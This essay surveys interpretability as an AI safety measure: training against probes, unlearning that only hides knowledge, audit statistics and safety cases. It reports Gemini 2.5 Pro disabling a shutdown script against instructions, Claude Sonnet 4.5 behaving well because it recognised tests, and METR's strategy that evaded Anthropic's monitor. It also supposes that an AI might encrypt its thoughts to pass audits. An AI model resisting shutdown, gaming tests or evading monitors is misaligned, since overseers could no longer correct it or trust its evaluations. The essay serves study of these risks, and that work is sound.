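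Developers could instead suppress the concept after training, when optimization can no longer move it. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that a finished network may still reach the same answers through neighbouring concepts. Blocking those as well damages everything else that relies on them. Its author guesses that a model with 90 percent of its ability to think about cats removed would probably be useless for other purposes, and adds that 90 percent may not be enough. A hiring model that had lost only 90 percent of its ability to consider race would not much help an employer facing a discrimination lawsuit. These are illustrations, not measurements, but incomplete removal would be a more serious problem for a catastrophic disposition.

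### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire has tried to train on internal readings without giving the model this way out. *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. To reward a quality as open-ended as truthfulness, developers usually have another language model judge the answers, but this can be slow and badly calibrated. Goodfire instead based the reward on probes of a model's activations.

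Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay on the company's research programme, accepts that a model trained directly against a probe will learn to fool it. It proposes running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose weights never change. The model in training writes an answer, the copy processes that answer, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Because the probe doesn't read the trained model's own activations, that model can raise its reward only by writing something different, not by moving a concept from one internal direction to another.

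According to Goodfire, the method worked well at removing hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. To check whether the model had learned to evade the probe, the researchers ran the probe on the trained model and were surprised that it could still detect hallucinations. This is the most encouraging result for critics of the repair claim, because the probe still worked after being used as a training signal. But Goodfire sells interpretability, and its essay gives no figures for how far hallucinations fell or what happened to the model's other abilities.

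Hallucination is also a favourable case because researchers can check a claim about, say, a historical date against a reference book and find out whether the model has improved or has only learned to satisfy the probe. Deception was difficult for Smith and colleagues because no such reference exists for it. A frozen copy also can't detect anything that doesn't affect the text. If a model privately intended to behave differently after deployment but wrote the same answers as an honest model until then, the copy would receive the same text and the probe would give the same rewards.

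### Supplying the trait from outside

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Anthropic developed the technique, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Researchers start from a plain-language description of the trait, produce activations with and without it, and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it, much as Anthropic did to build its sleeper-agent probes. They keep the vector from the layer where it steers the model most strongly. Developers can subtract this vector from the activations to counter a trait that a model picked up by accident in fine-tuning. The weights still carry the trait, so the correction works only while developers keep applying it.

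The more interesting use is preventive, and it runs against intuition, because developers add the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Let the two directions from the earlier example now represent flattery, and suppose the model starts with none, so that a₁ and a₂ are both zero. The fine-tuning examples happen to be flattering, which makes a sum of 1 the best fit. If the developers supply an amount s from outside, the loss is

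L = (1 − a₁ − a₂ − s)²

With s = 1, the loss is already zero, so gradient descent does not raise a₁ or a₂. When training ends, the developers remove s and the model is left without the trait. Unlike a penalty, this method creates no shortfall that the model could make up elsewhere. In practice the match will be rougher, since no single vector captures everything in the examples.

Goodfire wants to extend this kind of control to every training example. In its illustration, a model trains on text that does basic arithmetic in the voice of a pirate, and it learns both the arithmetic and the voice. To see what such a text would teach, Goodfire scores each sparse autoencoder feature i by

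score_i = mean over tokens of f_i · (d_i · g)

where f_i is the feature's strength, d_i is its direction and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that token. The scores showed that training would strengthen pirate features as well as mathematical ones, along with incidental ones such as a feature for transitional phrases beginning with "So". The obvious next step, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, eventually fails because the model finds another way to express the concept. Goodfire says that other algorithms do allow such a choice, and it lists preventative steering among its influences. It also concedes that its techniques so far shape only relatively simple behaviours, and that the meaning of a model's components can drift during training until the tools that read them go stale.

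Both approaches control what a model learns, which is easier than removing what it has already learned. But they require developers to recognise an unwanted trait when it appears. Pirate talk is easy to recognise, but a tendency that would matter only when a model could defeat its developers may have no label and may not come from any particular training example.

### Knowledge that only seemed to be gone

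More detailed evidence about removal comes from unlearning, which is meant to make a trained model forget dangerous material while keeping its other abilities. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a study of unlearning by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap in the Anthropic Fellows programme, the second part of a series on interpretability. They tested 23 publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with a cyberattack. The unlearning appeared to have worked on this standard test, since accuracy fell towards chance while general performance held up.

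Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Each question had four options, so random guessing would rank the correct one first about a quarter of the time. Some of the other nine models could therefore have retained part of the original model's knowledge even though they ranked the correct answer first on half of these questions or fewer.

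This second measurement needed only the models' output probabilities, but examining the models' internals showed how the knowledge was hidden. The methods with the best scores on the standard test acted like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but stayed weakly active on other text. Their activity added noise that wrecked the calculation of the answer without removing the knowledge. With several other methods, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it in its late layers. These methods also damaged the model's handling of text on other subjects.

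The researchers confirmed the account by undoing some of the changes to the neurons. In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia puts the size of the group at a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000, or roughly one in 10,000. An intervention with a control like this is much stronger evidence than a change in a test score.

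*Erase or Hide?* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about private information. It found that unlearning methods tend to leave the neurons that encode the information intact and add new neurons that suppress it, so later training can bring the information back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods in general create only an illusion of forgetting.

The Fellows' study covered public research models and no commercial Claude model, and it did not test whether the surviving knowledge would help anyone carry out an attack. It also bears on item 27 only indirectly, because unlearning methods generally train against what a model knows or says, and nobody trained these models against a detector of bad thoughts. Still, training towards a low score was enough to produce one without the forgetting that the score was supposed to indicate, even though the models had no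 motive to conceal anything.

Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly erased the knowledge might do badly on today's tests, because facts about cybersecurity are entangled with other subjects and removing them would damage knowledge of those subjects too. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Removing standard features to make a model forget a single author harmed the knowledge it was supposed to keep almost as much as the knowledge it was supposed to lose. Changing how the autoencoder learned its features made them more selective, and the edits then performed competitively with other unlearning methods. The experiment repaired a model using features found inside it, but under controlled conditions where the target was known exactly.

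Another option is to keep dangerous knowledge separate from the start. Anthropic and AE Studio have tried adding extra neurons to every layer, grouped into one removable module for each category of dual-use knowledge. When the model learns from text in a category, training updates only that category's module, so removing the module should remove the knowledge. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models. The method depends on sorting the training text by subject, which developers can do for virology or hacking, but they have no comparable set of texts for a disposition that arises from ordinary training.

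### Keeping some detectors out of training

In the earlier example, a clean result from a method that catches 95 percent of bad dispositions lowered the auditor's estimate from 20 percent to about 1 percent. But if developers train the model until that method detects nothing, however long that takes, a clean result is certain whether or not the disposition is still there. The estimate then stays at 20 percent, unless the auditor lowers it because the training may have removed the disposition.

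Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because developers run them constantly, so Goodfire would train with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. It would reserve slower methods, including activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model at length, for a thorough examination before release.

The value of the second set depends on how differently it works from the first. In the example, if hiding from the first method has no effect on the second, which also catches 95 percent, a clean result from the second still lowers the estimate to about 1 percent. If the second method now misses half of the dispositions it would have caught, its catch rate falls to 47.5 percent and a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 12 percent. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far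 share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and that they could all miss a model that violated it. It puts more trust in activation oracles because they can express more kinds of relationship.

It is also hard to keep a detector out of training, because developers who retrain a model until the detector's alarm stops are in effect using it for training. They can avoid this by using the alarm to look for the cause, such as a faulty set of training examples, and correcting that. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, and it also kept the Jacobian lens out of training in its experiment on ethical reflection.

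### Patches and steering wheels

In item 14, Yudkowsky predicted that training against a dangerous behaviour in a toy setting would produce "not-particularly-coherent local patches to thought processes", which would almost certainly break in a superintelligence facing circumstances far from its training. The unlearning results resemble this prediction, since a few dozen neurons that interfere with an answer are a local patch in a fairly literal sense. On this view, the frozen-probe result is little reassurance, because a hallucinating model isn't trying to defeat the probe and gains little from continuing to hallucinate.

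Hopeful researchers can point out that Shone and Dunlap found the patch. The standard test missed the knowledge, but a different measurement of the same models detected it, and the neurons responsible were few enough to identify. Reading the internals would therefore have shown the developers that their repair had failed. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, imagines going further, to something like a near-perfect brain scan that runs constantly while people use a model, though he says interpretability is very far from solved. Even thezvi, who thought the neuron findings important, warned against concluding from them that alignment will soon be handled.

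Goodfire argues that ruling out training on internal readings early could cut off real solutions, because many people assumed the approach must fail and relatively simple changes in its own experiments proved them wrong. It compares present-day training to steering a bus with a disconnected wheel and a fogged-up rear-view mirror. But it calls every proposal for keeping the readings trustworthy hypothetical, including its own to use separate tools for training and testing, and says that developers would need to test each one extensively before using it anywhere near a frontier training run.

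## Interpretability as one safeguard among several

Developers with several imperfect detectors still have to decide how far to trust a model that passes them all. In May 2025 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, argued that interpretability would improve the odds of catching a dangerous AI but would not provide high confidence, which he loosely defined as a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to reach that level of confidence.

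Nanda abandoned the argument that a deceptive AI can say whatever its makers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake the computation behind its words. He came to think this argument judged behavioural tests more strictly than interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and nobody has a correct answer to check them against. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of rough rules and partly learned patterns alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but he was not sure. Above all, he didn't know how anyone could show that deception was absent, or whether doing so would require understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of the model. He expected interpretability to be better at showing that a model has a fault than at ruling one out.

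Nanda left room for one surprise, because he felt unable to predict what a very large number of AI researchers might achieve. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He compared guaranteeing something about a neural network to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda still wanted people to work on interpretability and expected it to be moderately important.

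### The practical turn

During 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of the year, explains that the errors in sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away, and that networks often compensate when researchers disable one part, which hides what the part did. The team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and concluded that this had taught it little about whether they were useful.

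It now wants each project to have a proxy task, a measurable test on current models that, if researchers succeeded at it, would make them more confident about a larger goal. Examples include finding a planted objective and predicting which prompt change will stop a model from deceiving. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones.

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, largely because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The increase showed that the zero was misleading, but the 8 percent is not an exact measure of what the tests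 had missed, since the intervention only partly removed the awareness and might have had side effects.

In another case, black-box methods were enough to explain a model's behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it received notice that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even after researchers asked it not to. Nanda's team read its reasoning and found that it treated shutdown as breaking the instruction to finish the problems. When the prompt gave shutdown priority, the model always complied. The team no longer thinks white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

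### Researchers who still want a full explanation

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares behavioural tests to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. Each printout reveals only a little, so the programmer can easily misunderstand what is wrong. A debugger shows the program's whole state and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. The author also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

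The essay reports progress on small networks. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, and their explanation left out the neurons. The OpenAI team trained new models with sparse connections and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new method because its models are built to be easier to interpret. The author also concedes that every existing technique still scores zero on the most demanding tests of understanding.

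One commenter doubted that the goal was achievable even for a single question about a network. Being certain of the answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, and therefore understanding the rest of the network too. Another commenter replied that practical tools are limited because using their readings to correct models makes the models more likely to become unreadable, whereas a deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause.

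*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that the practical approach rewards the wrong work. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but others judge their methods against black-box methods that don't require it. The methods that remain in use are those that do better in this comparison, whether or not they explain anything. This is a fair warning, though researchers who don't make such comparisons can also mislead themselves, as the work on autoencoders showed.

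How long the work can take matters more than either objection. The commenter who defended ambitious research thought a promising project might need ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Google DeepMind's team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to results expected within two to five. If the time claim is right about when dangerous systems will arrive, the ambitious programme might succeed too late.

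### Critics who prefer behavioural methods

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues that almost anything people hope to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. It predicts that DeepMind, if it ever found deception in a GPT-like model, would most likely do so through ordinary prompting. The Gemini investigation fits this prediction, although it found confusion rather than deception. Potts gives another example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025. Its behaviour revealed the problem, and developers corrected it by changing its later training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit responsible.

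The 2023 essay also quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, on why a scan for deceptive thoughts could find none. Just as a robot that cleans factories doesn't need a plan for what to do in a jungle, an AI that has never had a chance to seize power doesn't need a plan for doing so. It might behave well whenever an overseer is present. This is a strong objection to searching for plans, but it applies equally to behavioural tests, because such a model would behave well in them too.

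The essay's author later accepted that some of its claims were wrong and became more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering models. Sparse autoencoders have since disappointed many researchers, but steering exposed a problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ordinary tests had missed, so the claim that behavioural methods do every job better is too strong.

Another critic doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince outsiders that the model was deceptive. This matters even if researchers interpret the internals correctly, because Amodei hoped that such evidence might justify a slowdown. In practice, researchers may need to use that evidence to find a situation in which the model visibly misbehaves.

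Nanda's case for interpretability doesn't require it to beat behavioural tests. A weaker method still helps if it makes different mistakes.

### What a second audit adds

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous disposition. An audit catches 80 percent of such models and clears 90 percent of sound ones. If p is the initial chance, c the catch rate and q the share of sound models cleared, the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is

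p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)q] = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81),

or about 2.4 percent. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 20 of those would pass, along with 810 of the 900 sound ones. The other 170 would set off the alarm, and 90 of them would be sound, so an alarm would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

The value of a second audit with the same error rates depends on whether it makes the same mistakes.

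| Audits that the model has passed | Dangerous models left | Sound models left | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Two, with independent errors | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |
| Two, where the second catches only half of the dangerous models that the first missed | 10 | 729 | 1.4% |
| Two, with errors in exactly the same cases | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

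Auditors could measure how often two methods miss the same faults by running both on a set of 100 planted faults. If each method misses 20, both should miss about four of the same faults if their errors are independent, and all 20 if their errors are identical.

White-box and black-box checks probably miss some of the same faults, but not all. In AuditBench, a black-box tool exposed one fault that no white-box tool helped to find, but neither kind helped much with the models that were hardest to audit. One cause of such shared failures is that the same AI agent chose how to use every tool, so a poor guess by the agent could make them all fail. Hubinger's cleaning robot example suggests a deeper cause, which is that a model's text and activations will both look innocent if nothing in a test prompts it to consider misbehaving.

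How developers connect the checks also matters. Nanda compares a good set of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. He suggests monitoring models in use by constantly running probes, which need little compute, and having a language model look more closely whenever a probe responds. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher said that a language model should usually do the classifying but that probes are much faster and use much less compute.

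This arrangement saves money, but the second check can't catch anything the first one missed. If the probe catches 90 percent of bad actions and the language model recognises 90 percent of those, the two together catch 81 percent, fewer than either alone. If the language model read everything and developers investigated any alarm from either check, the two would catch 99 percent, assuming independent errors. But developers would pay much more and investigate more false alarms.

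### Three hundred test cases

The 80 percent catch rate in the example is an assumption. To estimate a real audit's catch rate, researchers need known faults, and in practice they mostly plant these themselves. If the audit misses a share m of faults, the chance that it misses none of n independent test cases is (1 − m)^n. With m = 1 percent and n = 300, this is about 5 percent. So researchers need about 300 cases without a miss to claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 percent. With one miss, they would need about 475 cases. To support Nanda's 99.9 percent, they would need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

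Published tests are much smaller. Even a perfect score on AuditBench's 56 models would show only that the miss rate was probably below about 5 percent. The models cover 14 behaviours, with four versions of each. If all four versions of a behaviour were equally easy to catch, the test would in effect have 14 cases, and the limit would be about 19 percent. Anthropic has reported four tests of its own audit with planted faults, and even a perfect record would be compatible with missing half of all faults.

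The calculation also treats the test cases as a random sample of the faults that the audit will face, but nobody can draw such a sample of catastrophic dispositions. Suppose an audit misses 1 percent of faults of the kinds that researchers planted, but one dangerous model in ten has a different kind that it always misses. The overall miss rate is then about 11 percent. If the initial estimate of danger is the same 10 percent and the audit clears 90 percent of sound models, a model with a clean result still has a 1.3 percent chance of being dangerous, about ten times the 0.12 percent implied by the test scores. Testing more faults of the familiar kinds would not reveal the difference.

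### Safety cases

Developers can combine interpretability results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three arguments that such a case might include for models at AI Safety Level 4, a capability level the company had not yet defined. One relied on interpretability, another on controlling what a model could do, and the third on the incentives that training gives it. Grosse conceded that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

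In the interpretability sketch, researchers first look for features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. They then monitor these features while people use the model, including inside the company. If the features are active more than a handful of times, the company withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how researchers would find the features. Automated labelling requires examples of text on which a feature is active, but by design these features should almost never be active in ordinary use. Researchers could look for them in models with planted faults, or work backwards from bad outcomes, but they would then have to show that the same features also respond to faults nobody planted.

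False alarms are another difficulty. If a detector wrongly flags one conversation in a million and people hold 10 million conversations a day, it will raise about ten false alarms on the first day. The company would have to withdraw a sound model almost at once or raise the threshold.

Anthropic later tried to write a complete safety case. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and described nine representative routes to catastrophic harm in about 60 pages. Anthropic knew of no comparable document from another leading developer. Bowman says that real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. He also found that the usual approach of dividing the argument into capability, alignment and control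 was inadequate for today's models.

This kind of document is now part of company policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes rules for regular Risk Reports and for outside review of them. The reports appear every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The policy also includes public safety goals, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review since April 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, points out that the reports' timetable doesn't match the release of new models.

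The interpretability sketch would have required Anthropic to withdraw a model after a worrying reading. In the report on Claude Mythos Preview, people instead weighed the readings alongside other evidence and based their verdict mainly on the model's behaviour and on monitored use. This is a more realistic role for tools with unknown error rates, but it leaves more to the judgement of a company that wants to release the model.

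### When every layer fails together

Pessimists can reply that this arithmetic fits accidental failures better than deliberate evasion. A capable AI that knew how its auditors worked could try to pass every audit, and if it evaded one, it would be more likely to evade the others. In the worst case, as one commenter on the OpenAI researcher's essay put it, such an AI might encrypt its thoughts and comply with every test until it was too late.

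In the example, suppose 10 of the 100 dangerous models can evade any audit, and each audit catches eight in nine of the other 90, which keeps the overall catch rate at 80 percent. After two clean results, about 11 dangerous models remain and the chance of danger is 1.5 percent. A third audit doesn't reduce that chance, because nearly all the remaining dangerous models are ones that no audit can catch.

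Nanda largely agrees with the pessimists about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He sees three options: refrain from building it, rely on less capable AI systems to find better safeguards first, or gamble on deploying it without reliable safeguards. He disagrees with the pessimists mainly about the systems that come before superintelligence. These could still be dangerous, but he thinks they will probably be much easier to evaluate and control, and that they could help with the next generation if people use them safely.

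The evidence from Mythos Preview is mixed. Its failure to keep a password secret suggests that it would struggle to maintain a complicated deception, but METR's best strategy for evading Anthropic's internal monitor almost always succeeded. Today's systems may therefore be poor at hiding their intentions while some of the safeguards around them are already weak.

Even if each generation can be audited, the remaining risks add up. If ten successive models each start with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and each passes two independent audits, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 5 percent. If the two audits always err together, it is about 22 percent. These figures assume the audits stay equally good as the models improve, which the pessimists deny. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI strong enough to check a more capable one is already dangerous. Nanda's plan depends on AI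 that can do useful safety research while people can still catch it if it deceives them.
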